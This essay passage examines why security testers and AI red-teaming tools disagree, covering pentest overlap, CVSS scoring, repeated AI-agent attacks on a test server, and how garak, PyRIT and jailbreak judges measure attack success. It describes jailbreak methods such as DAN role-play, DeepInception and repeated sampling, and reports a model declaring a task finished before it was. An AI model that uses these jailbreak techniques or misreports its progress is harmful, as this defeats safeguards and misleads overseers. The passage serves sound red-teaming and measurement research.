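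Lin and colleagues published the title of every finding, so readers can estimate the overlap between testers by matching titles. The overlap averages about 10% across all 45 pairs. The two testers with the most valid findings had 13 each and seem to have shared none. Both reported problems with Dell management devices, but one reported the factory password and the other outdated software. Counting these as the same finding would raise their overlap slightly.

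About 40 of the 49 flaws were each found by only one tester. On average, each tester therefore found four flaws that the other nine missed, and an eleventh tester would probably have found several more.

Capture-recapture can badly underestimate the number of flaws with data like these. Two of the testers made eight and seven valid findings, with three in common. That gives an estimated total of 8 × 7 / 3, or about 19 flaws, but the group had already found 49. The estimate is too low because two of the three shared findings were the remote-control device and the factory password, which most of the group found. A client who hired only these two testers could have concluded that they had found most of the problems.

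The testers disagreed this much even though they worked in similar ways. All ten began by scanning the network, used automated tools and checked the results by hand. Small decisions led them to different findings. One tester noticed a directory server, wrote that it was worth investigating later and never went back to it, while others reported a flaw there. The best performers also balanced scanning with careful manual checks, whereas weaker ones relied too heavily on their tools.

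Software also affected which devices the testers could exploit. No human tester broke into an older Dell device, because modern browsers would not load its outdated login page. ARTEMIS, an AI agent the researchers built, got in using a command-line program that could bypass the browser restriction. But ARTEMIS struggled with the remote-control device that eight people had exploited, because it could not operate a graphical interface.

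The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. With the hints, it found each flaw at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but had failed to recognise the opportunities. The same difficulty may explain why overlap was so much higher in XBOW's trial, where testers knew that each exercise contained a flaw and so had much less searching to do.

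The 10% figure probably understates how well professionals would agree in an ordinary test. Lin and colleagues note that most tests last one to two weeks, and extra time would let testers find more of the same flaws. Most clients would also set a smaller scope than 8,000 machines. The researchers told the testers to work "as you normally would", so the result does not show how well they would agree if they all followed one written method.

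### Disagreement about severity

Three of the ten professionals reported that people could search the university's directory without a password. One rated the severity high, another medium, and the third informational. The researchers rated two of the reports critical and the other low. The testers had not all found the same consequences, and the one who rated the problem informational had found that it exposed 27,000 users.

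CVSS scores are supposed to be comparable whoever does the scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 196 CVSS users each rate four security problems from written descriptions, using version 3.1.

The participants often disagreed about basic facts. In one example, an attacker could store a malicious script in a web page, and the script would run when somebody opened the page. Participants had to decide whether opening the page counted as user involvement. The official guidance says it does, but only 58% of participants chose that answer.

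Such a choice can change the final rating. The earlier example of an assistant that reads a web page with hidden instructions scored 6.5, or "medium", because the victim had to ask the assistant to read the page. A scorer who decided that this did not count as user involvement would use 0.85 instead of 0.62 in the formula, raising the score to 7.5, or "high".

Participants found it even harder to decide whether an attack could affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The researchers examined this question for five flaws, and on each one about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other.

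Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, mixed with two that were new to them. The table shows how many gave a problem a different severity level the second time.

| Problem | People who rated it again | Changed the severity level |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious script stored in a web page | 32 | 13 (41%) |
| Web server that reveals its version | 32 | 11 (34%) |
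| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 12 (44%) |
| Missing protection for a cookie | 27 | 15 (56%) |

The headline result is that 68% of people changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 changed, or 43%. That is still a lot, because the same people rated the same descriptions using the same system.

Scores for typical flaws are probably more consistent than the study suggests. Wunder and colleagues looked for cases that experts found difficult, and chose the script and the Acrobat flaw for the second survey because participants had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws. Some participants thought the other two problems were not vulnerabilities. Testing firms can also have a colleague check the score, and 55% of the participants said this happened often or always.

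Participants with more years of CVSS experience were not more accurate. Those who said they consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. This does not prove that the documents helped, because careful people may be more likely to read instructions. But it suggests that publishing a standard will not achieve much if its users don't read it.

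### The same AI attacker, 100 times

AI agents can disagree as much as people do. Lin and colleagues ran two versions of ARTEMIS with different models on the university network. One version made six valid findings and the other made nine, but only one or two seem to have been the same. Because each version ran only once, the difference could be due to the models or to chance.

Repeated runs can separate the two. A person attacking a system for the second time remembers the first attempt, but a language model can start afresh each time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberate weaknesses: a shop website vulnerable to SQL injection, a weak password for remote login, and a collection of confidential files that anyone could list. Each model's instructions specified the tools and the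 order of attack, much as a written method would for a human tester.

The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs exploited each weakness.

| Model | SQL injection | Weak password | Open files | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92 | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 83 | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44 | 42 | 79 | 25 |

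A single run could be very misleading. Qwen exploited the SQL injection in 44% of its runs, so two runs chosen at random would give the same result only about half the time (0.44² + 0.56² = 51%). Two Gemini runs would agree 85% of the time. If runs are independent, running Qwen three times would raise its chance of exploiting the weakness at least once from 44% to 82% (1 − 0.56³).

The models also failed for different reasons. In 52 runs, Qwen reported that it had finished before it had exploited every weakness. GPT-4o-mini used all 25 permitted steps in 23 runs with at least one weakness left. Gemini stopped early in eight runs after a scan made the server appear to be switched off, although a different scan setting would have found it.

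Claude failed in 39 of its 100 runs, all because Anthropic's overloaded servers cut them short. It exploited all three weaknesses in each of the other 61. Erdem classified the interruptions as safety refusals in an earlier draft, before checking the full logs. A client who saw only the success rate might make the same mistake.

Detailed instructions did not make the models work the same way. GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences over its 100 runs, compared with 48 for Gemini and 69 for Qwen. It also usually started with the open files, although the instructions put the website first. But it listed the open files in 98 of its 100 runs, so a different sequence did not always lead to a different finding.

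The test conditions differed slightly between models. Claude ran with a setting that makes a model's choices more random, and Qwen had access to its whole conversation while the other models had only the most recent part. The models were also small or already old when they were tested in March 2026. The best models available now would probably exploit all three weaknesses in nearly every run, so measuring their consistency would require a harder target.

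### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies had several qualified professionals test the same realistic system using the same written method. Lin and colleagues came closest, and they could extend their design to do this.

Researchers could recruit 20 professionals and randomly assign half to follow a detailed procedure, such as OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide. The other half would work as they normally do. Each tester would have 40 hours to attack a separate copy of the same company's network, so that one person's attack could not alter what another saw.

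The researchers would plant equal numbers of flaws that the guide covers and flaws that it does not. They would record the testers' screens to check whether those with the guide followed it. Reviewers who did not know each tester's group would then decide which findings were valid, which were duplicates and how severe each was.

If testers with the guide agreed more and found more of the planted flaws, the case for shared methods would be much stronger. If they agreed more but missed more of the flaws the guide didn't cover, part of their agreement would have come from searching a smaller area. If they agreed no more than the other group, the recordings would help show whether they had ignored the guide or followed it and still reached different results.

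Every tester should also attack a second network of similar difficulty. Someone who finds many flaws in one network may be skilled or lucky, and a second result would help tell which. It would also show whether each tester misses the same kinds of flaw in both networks.

Lin and colleagues paid $2,000 for about ten hours of work, so a 40-hour test would cost $8,000 at the same rate. Having twenty people test two networks each would cost $320,000, plus the expense of building the networks and reviewing the findings. That is a lot for a university department, but several large testing firms or a regulator could afford it.

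## Why AI attack tools give different results on the same model

In 2024, researchers at the technology company Fujitsu ran four free tools against the same four language models and got very different results (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*). The tools were garak, PyRIT, Giskard (from a company of the same name) and CyberSecEval (a set of tests from Meta focused on models that write code). The table shows each tool's ASR with its own jailbreak prompts.

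| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

These results come from older versions of the tools, used in the second half of 2024: garak 0.9.0.14, Giskard 2.14.4 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2.2. But the gaps between the tools are far too large to be chance. On GPT-4o, the rough 95% interval is 52% to 58% for garak and 6% to 12% for PyRIT. The easiest model to jailbreak was also Mistral Small in PyRIT's results, but Command R in the results from the other three tools.

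The tools sent different prompts and used different methods to judge answers and count successes. According to Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, such choices can change the ASR by 50 percentage points or more. Fujitsu's comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, because switching tools changed several at once. Later experiments have examined judging and counting more closely.

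### Different prompts

Brokman and colleagues sorted about 35 types of attack into five groups to compare the tools, but attacks within a group still differed greatly. Garak's jailbreaks included "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which tell a model to play a character with no rules, while CyberSecEval's were prompt injections. An appendix to the paper also classifies a Giskard test as a jailbreak. That test adds control characters to an input and checks whether the output changes much, so a model could fail it without giving a forbidden answer.

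PyRIT's results depended partly on the researchers, who had to build some of its attacks by following Microsoft's instructions. They also depended on the kind of attack. On GPT-4o, PyRIT succeeded with 9% of single prompts but in 45% of multi-turn conversations. On Llama 3, the rates were 7% and 9%. A tester who used only single prompts would have thought the two models were about equally secure. However, there were only 20 conversations per model, so the rough interval for GPT-4o's 45% runs from 23% to 67%.

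### Different judges

To find out how often the tools' judges were wrong, Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 answers by hand. In the worst case, garak's judges misclassified 37% of the attacks that had succeeded. The researchers left out answers that were hard to classify, so the judges probably make more mistakes in ordinary use.

Some judging mistakes came from very simple rules. In one example, a model playing DAN wrote that it was willing to produce unethical content, but Giskard's judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded a failed attack. In another, garak's judge searched for "ANTI-DAN:" with a colon. The model had adopted the character but began its answer with "ANTI-DAN here!", so the judge didn't detect it. The rest of that answer promised help "with the utmost caution and safety in mind", so a client worried about harmful content might not count it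 as a successful attack.

PyRIT used language models as judges. The researchers found these judges the most reliable overall, but they still made mistakes. One attack asked for a standard answer and a "jailbreak" answer to the same question. The model refused in the first and explained how to hide online activity in the second. The judge identified the advice but treated any refusal as a sign that the attack had failed.

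Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly rejects. Together they determine the ASR that a tester will see on average:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 20% of attacks really succeed and the judge misses 37% of the successful ones (a sensitivity of 63%). If the judge's specificity is 95%, the observed success rate is 0.20 × 0.63 + 0.80 × 0.05, or about 17%. If its specificity is 80%, the observed rate is 0.20 × 0.63 + 0.80 × 0.20, or about 29%. Two tools with these judges would report different success rates for the same model even if they had sent the same prompts and received the same answers.

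False alarms matter more as models become safer. If 1% of attacks succeed, the judge with 95% specificity will give a measured success rate of about 5.6%, and nearly nine in ten of the attacks it marks as successful will have failed.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true ASR, but only if those error rates also hold for the model under test. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft illustrate the problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with two systems that each fail on half of all attacks. The judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good answers.

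Judge errors probably explain only part of the gap in Fujitsu's results. For jailbreaks on GPT-4o, Brokman and colleagues put the margin of error from judging at about 17 percentage points for garak and 9 for PyRIT. Even at the low end of its range, garak's rate would be 38%, more than twice PyRIT's highest plausible rate of 18%.

A later study by Fujitsu researchers, *When Scanners Lie*, looked only at judging. The researchers ran garak 0.13.2 against three newer models and saved about 23,000 prompts and answers. They then scored the same answers twice, once with garak's own judges, most of which followed fixed rules, and once with xAI's model Grok 4.1. The two sets of scores disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement was highest, at 97%, in a test of whether models will support false claims.

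The researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a referee to decide which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, it agreed with garak's judges on 72% of answers and with Grok on 89%, though garak's judges did better in four categories. Grok's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Grok and GPT-5.2 are both language models and can make the same mistakes. The only human check came from the paper's first author, who labelled 200 answers and agreed with the referee on 93%.

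Better judging was also cheap. The scan cost just under $15. Replacing the few worst of garak's judges with Grok added 15 cents and raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. Replacing all 22 judges added $5.25 and raised accuracy to 89.3%, slightly lower than with 17 replaced.

How a judge works also matters, even when the model behind it stays the same. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges from the research literature on two sets of human-labelled answers, 730 in all. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful.

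JailbreakBench's judge, which uses a model to give a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but only 65% of the answers it flagged were real jailbreaks. JADES's developers created the first set of answers, which could have favoured JADES, but it also did best on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival judge. Both sets are entirely in English.

A judge can be badly wrong when harmful requests are translated from English into other languages. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success in 96.0% of cases, while a judge based on the language model Qwen3 counted one in 2.7%. They then read 50 of the final answers from one of the models, Vicuna.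 In 31 of them, Vicuna had neither refused nor helped, but had only translated the request back into English.

A simple judge can also count fewer successes than the Qwen3 judge. A classifier that counted 63% of the translation cases as successes counted none for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside a science-fiction story. The Qwen3 judge counted 37% of the DeepInception cases as successes. A single correction, such as subtracting 20 points from every rate, would therefore not make two judges' results comparable.

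Developers have started to measure these errors. Garak's developers compare its detectors with labelled answers and grade them in five tiers, from "excellent" to "critical". An example results file from January 2026 lists 38 detectors as evaluated, although some of the labels come from language models. Microsoft tests PyRIT's scorers against human labels. Testers can now check how accurate a judge is before they rely on attack success rates calculated from its verdicts, which would have been much harder in 2024.

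### Different ways of counting

An attack that works on 5% of attempts can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% or 92%, depending on how the tester counts. One tester may report the share of answers that were harmful, which is 5%. Another may try each request 50 times and report the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the second tester would report about 92%.

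Garak reports hit@k alongside the ordinary attack success rate (ASR). The share of harmful answers is a better guide than hit@k to how often a user who asks once will get a harmful answer.

The 92% figure also depends on every request having the same 5% chance of success. If all the successes came from a few requests that work every time, more tries would not raise the success rate.

False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 92% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 50 tries. At the 3.9% error rate that JADES achieved on the second of Mu's sets, the chance would still be 86%. PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as it gets a "true" verdict (Microsoft, 2026), so one false alarm can stop the attack before it finds a real failure.

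Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of answers an attack is allowed can affect its measured success rate. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception on 32%. But the rewriting attack could get up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception got one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in this second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

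In another experiment, they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, at a common default setting, the judge that looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. Some answers counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. A rough check by hand suggested that the model had given harmful answers to about 42% of the requests.

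### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would not be a fair test of which drug is better. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures what the researchers say it measures.

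They recommend that researchers begin by writing down a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criterion:** exactly which answers count as a failure of the system.
- **Goal distribution:** which harmful requests the researchers care about, and how common each kind is.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

Researchers must also specify how they combine the results of several attempts at one request. Actual tests use a judge to approximate the success criterion and a list of prompts to approximate the goal distribution, and either approximation can be poor.

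Fujitsu's comparison does not meet the first condition. A success for garak could mean the model had adopted a character, while a success for PyRIT could mean it had given harmful advice. The difference between 55% and 9% therefore does not show which tool is better at attacking GPT-4o.

Chouldechova and colleagues found similar problems in well-known papers on jailbreaks. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model chooses its words, and GCG adds a computed string of characters to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

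Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG got only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 has a 98% chance of including at least one that is. The comparison would have been fairer if GCG had also had 392 tries, using strings produced during the 500 steps that led to its final one.

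Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to see whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to produce a harmful answer, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and those small chances added up over 49 tries. Most of the apparent power of Generation Exploitation therefore seems to have come from repeated attempts.

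Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a study by Chu and colleagues that tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries per request but tried the plain requests only once. When they sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the model set to give very random outputs, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

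The 83% may itself be too high. It came from a classifier that Huang and colleagues had released. When Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier from the same source in their experiment with plain requests, it counted successes on 80% of requests, while a check by hand found about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues used an even more random setting, which could have produced even more incoherent text. Repetition clearly helps an attacker, but it may not work nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

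Bad prompts can make an attack success rate invalid even if the successes are counted fairly. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's rules on political activity more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one that would clearly break the rules if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. Several asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to do so. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

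In another cited example, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared safer. With a rule-based judge, an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Finding failures without measuring rates

Many testers would say they use these tools to find failures and don't care about the exact rate. Garak's FAQ describes the tool as a way to discover unwanted outputs, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that their argument does not apply to red-teaming meant only to show that a failure is possible. If a bank's chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another, the bank should fix it whether the attack worked once in five tries or once in 500.

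The reply is sound when a person has confirmed the failure and the client intends to fix it. Differences between tools can then be an advantage, though Fujitsu's comparison does not show how much the failures found by the tools overlap.

The judge's accuracy matters even to a tester who only wants to find failures. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 63%. It will flag 126 of the harmful answers and miss 74. It will also flag 40 harmless answers if its specificity is 95%, or 160 if its specificity is 80%. A reviewer can weed out 40 fairly quickly, but with 160, more than half of the flagged answers will be false alarms. The tester should also read a sample of the answers that passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones won't reveal the 74 missed.

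The reply no longer works when the tester finds nothing, because a clean result means little without enough tries and a reliable judge.

It also fails when a company wants to know whether a repair worked, because that means comparing the rates from two scans. Both scans should use the same prompts, judge, number of tries and tool version. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that "No garak score is stable over time" and that newer versions will most likely give the same system a worse overall score. A company that updated garak between scans could conclude that its repair had made the system less safe.

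In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Measuring cost partly deals with the problem of counting attempts, since an attack normally costs more if it needs 50 tries than if it works the first time. But a person or a program still has to judge whether the model helped.

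## Whether checklists and instructions narrow what testers find

Two scans that use the same prompts, judge and number of tries are comparable, but they also search the same places. Written methods for human testers have a similar drawback, because testers who spend time on the items in a checklist have less time to look elsewhere. Two experiments have measured parts of this effect, one with people attacking a medical records system and the other with a language model attacking other models.

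### A medical records system tested in two ways

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly 4 million lines of code. Clinics and hospitals in Haiti, Tanzania, Bangladesh and elsewhere use it.

For the systematic method, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases based on ASVS, OWASP's list of security requirements. In one, an administrator tries to create an account with the password "Passw0rd", which the system should reject. The test cases covered 63 of the 87 basic ASVS requirements that applied to OpenMRS. Two people ran each test case independently, and a third person ran it if their results differed.

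In a software security course, 62 graduate students each spent three hours exploring software for flaws without a script. They filmed their sessions and described the flaws aloud as they found them. Half of the students surveyed had worked in industry for a year or less, and most had little security experience. The class submitted 484 reports, which contained 185 different flaws after the researchers removed duplicates and mistakes.

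| | Written test cases | Free exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 37 | 185 |
| More severe flaws | 32 | 165 |
| OWASP Top 10 categories covered, out of 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Average flaws per hour, as reported by student teams | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The totals are not a fair comparison, because the students spent a combined 186 hours exploring and the researchers did not try to match that effort. The hourly rates are fairer, but the students estimated their own times. They also explored at the end of the course, after writing test cases for the same system and learning more about security, so the earlier systematic work may explain some of exploration's advantage.

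Of the 185 flaws found through exploration, 100 were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in another user's browser. A student who discovered that one form accepted a script could try the same trick on the next form. The other 85 flaws were still more than twice as many as the test cases revealed.

The test cases' lead in breadth depends on a single flaw. It counted under both of the categories that the explorers missed: software and data integrity failures, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf. Without it, each method would have covered seven categories. The spread of findings across categories is better evidence of breadth. Injection flaws, which include cross-site scripting, made up 64% of what the explorers found, while the largest category for the test cases, authentication failures, made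 up 35%.

The two methods found few of the same flaws. Elder and colleagues also used two kinds of automated tool, and all four methods together found 1,033 different flaws, only 30 of which were found by more than one method. The explorers found 28 of those 30 and the test cases found 26, so 24 were common to both (28 + 26 − 30). Together, the explorers and the test cases found 198 different flaws (37 + 185 − 24), so the overlap was 12%. The test cases missed 161 of the 185 flaws that the explorers found, and the 62 explorers missed 13 of the 37 that the test cases found.

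### Earlier studies with the opposite result

Elder and colleagues repeated work that Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams began in 2011 with two smaller medical records systems, OpenEMR and Tolven. A 2013 paper, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system, PatientOS, and concluded that systematic manual testing was more effective than exploratory testing. The table shows the flaws found per hour in all four systems.

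| System | Written test cases | Free exploration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Tolven | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| PatientOS | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| OpenMRS | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The earlier studies had far fewer explorers, with six for OpenEMR and one each for Tolven and PatientOS. The person who explored Tolven found nothing in 15 hours, and the one who explored PatientOS found one flaw in 14 hours. When one explorer in a group of 62 runs out of ideas, somebody else will probably have another, but a lone explorer has no other source of ideas.

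The rate for written test cases stayed between 0.55 and 0.94 in all four systems, while the rate for exploration ranged from zero to 2.22. This is only suggestive because the systems and testers differed, but it fits the idea that a written method makes results depend less on the tester.

Results from test cases depend more on who wrote the list. In the earlier studies, 58 of the 137 test cases for each system concerned logging, meaning the records a system keeps of what its users do. Only 5 of the 131 test cases for OpenMRS did, because the basic level of ASVS has just two logging requirements. Testers found more logging flaws with the earlier test cases, and Elder and colleagues suggest that the difference between the lists may explain why. In OpenMRS, testers using the test cases found three logging flaws, and the explorers found nine others.

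Even so, each method found flaws that the others missed, which was also the main finding of the earlier studies. Elder and colleagues also published detailed rules for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. Seth (2023) later followed their method to test other kinds of security tool on the same system, so that the results could be compared.

### Forty-five versions of the same instructions

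People who red-team AI systems also work from written instructions, although these are usually looser than a test case. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never defined a harmful answer, while others set out detailed categories. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

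Some of the same researchers also wrote the 2024 review, subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", which found no consensus on how to run AI red-teaming and listed design questions for organisers to answer and document. The new paper examines one of those questions, how specific the testers' instructions should be. Precise instructions might confine testers to a few risks, but vague ones might give them too little information to attack well.

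The researchers started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, including the set given to the ten professionals who attacked the university network. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of precision, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most precise also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin.

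GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with a standard method. The researchers tried each attack on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the answers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Area of harm | Broad area | Narrower type | Specific example |
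|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Vague and very precise instructions worked best only for psychological harm, although the overall figures show the same pattern. For the other two areas, success fell as the instructions became more precise. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and only about 5% when they were more precise. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit requests about severe dangers trigger the model's refusals, while broader ones get through. If so, a precise instruction can lead testers to make the requests that a model is most likely to refuse. But each figure for a specific example rests on the one example that the researchers chose, and a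 less notorious danger than ricin might have given a different result.

Instructions with examples of attacks or topics did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). Instructions that defined harm did worse than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) both did better than medium-length ones (14.9%).

These last three comparisons are weaker evidence than the table. The researchers assigned the area of harm and the level of precision, and tried every combination with every set of instructions. For examples, definitions and length, they only recorded how the instructions differed. Only two of the five original sets included examples, and two included definitions, so the instructions with examples may have done better because of something else in those two texts.

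A second round of the experiment, in which a leading proprietary model wrote the attacks, illustrates the problem. The effects of examples and definitions were not statistically significant (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182) when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five original texts. Both became highly significant without that allowance, but the analysis could then more easily mistake other differences between the texts for an effect of examples or definitions. The effects of precision and length were significant either way.

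The researchers also conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the target model, but they base this on five open-weight models that were all fairly easy to attack. In that analysis, a typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. When the researchers added a much better-defended proprietary model, the variation between targets grew so much that the figure for a change of target model works out at about 5.7.

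No human testers took part. A model is likely to follow instructions more literally than a person, who may skim, misread or ignore them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm may lower success by triggering safety refusals. If the attacking model is the one refusing, a human tester given the same definition might not refuse.

The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied the successes were. If 17 attacks in 100 succeed, they may have exposed 17 different problems or the same problem 17 times. A few published examples suggest that the wording of instructions affects the kind of attack. When the target harm was breach of copyright, one attack written from short instructions asked for a game concept modelled on Cyberpunk 2077, while one written from longer instructions asked for code to get around a private service's login. To find out whether instructions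 narrow the search, researchers would have to count the different kinds of failure that testers find with each version of the instructions.

The paper's practical advice does not depend on these details. It recommends publishing the instructions, or at least a description of them, with the results, because "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

### What a checklist costs and what it prevents

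The case against checklists is that testers stop at the end of the list, even if it omits something important. *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) examined the 60 security test scripts that one US body used to certify medical records software. The body's criteria dealt mainly with features such as passwords and encryption. Austin and colleagues exploited several common coding flaws in two medical records systems, and the scripts would not have detected any of these flaws.

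People working from a long list can also end up choosing the same few items. The students on Elder and colleagues' course worked in separate teams, with some freedom to choose what to test, and wrote more than 390 test cases. The researchers kept only 86. They rejected some for poor quality, but many were duplicates, because the teams generally chose the easier security concepts.

Defenders of checklists reply that testers without one skip dull checks that often reveal a flaw, such as trying to create an account with a bad password. In OpenMRS, testers using the test cases found 13 authentication flaws and the explorers found 10, although the explorers found five times as many flaws overall. A checklist also helps testers who forget things, like the professional who never went back to the directory server on the university network.

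This reply is strongest for small engagements. Even 62 explorers missed about a third of what the test cases found, and few clients can hire 62 people. A client who hires one explorer might get the inspired tester or the one who finds nothing in 15 hours. A list guarantees that somebody checks the basics, but it does harm if the tester or client treats it as the whole job.

### When testers share a blind spot

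A shared checklist makes testers' findings overlap more and lowers the capture-recapture estimate, and both effects grow as the checklist gets shorter. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and two testers each find 30 of them. They look only for flaws on the checklist but otherwise search independently. The last column of the table gives the capture-recapture estimate, which is 30 × 30 divided by the number of flaws both testers found.

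| Flaws the checklist covers | Shared flaws | Overlap | Different flaws found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 18% | 51 | 100 |
| 60 | 15 | 33% | 45 | 60 |
| 45 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 45 |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |

In the last row, the testers agree perfectly and the estimate implies that nothing is left to find, although 70 flaws remain. The estimate always equals the number of flaws on the checklist, so hiring a third tester with the same list would not correct it.

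Testers who don't share a checklist can still miss the same flaws. On OpenMRS, the explorers and the people running test cases all attacked the running system from outside, without reading its code. The explorers found 37 flaws and the people running test cases found 185, with 24 in common, which gives an estimated total of 37 × 185 / 24, or about 285. But the tools that read the source code found 823 flaws, only one of which had been found by any other method. Most were minor, but 142 were among the more severe. A client who relied on the estimate would have thought that the two groups had missed about 87 flaws, when they had missed at least 835.

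In AI red-teaming, the wording of the instructions can create a blind spot. Two teams whose instructions mention only physical harm may agree closely about the model's answers on poisons and explosives, and neither may notice that the model reproduces whole copyrighted novels.

### Ways to widen the search

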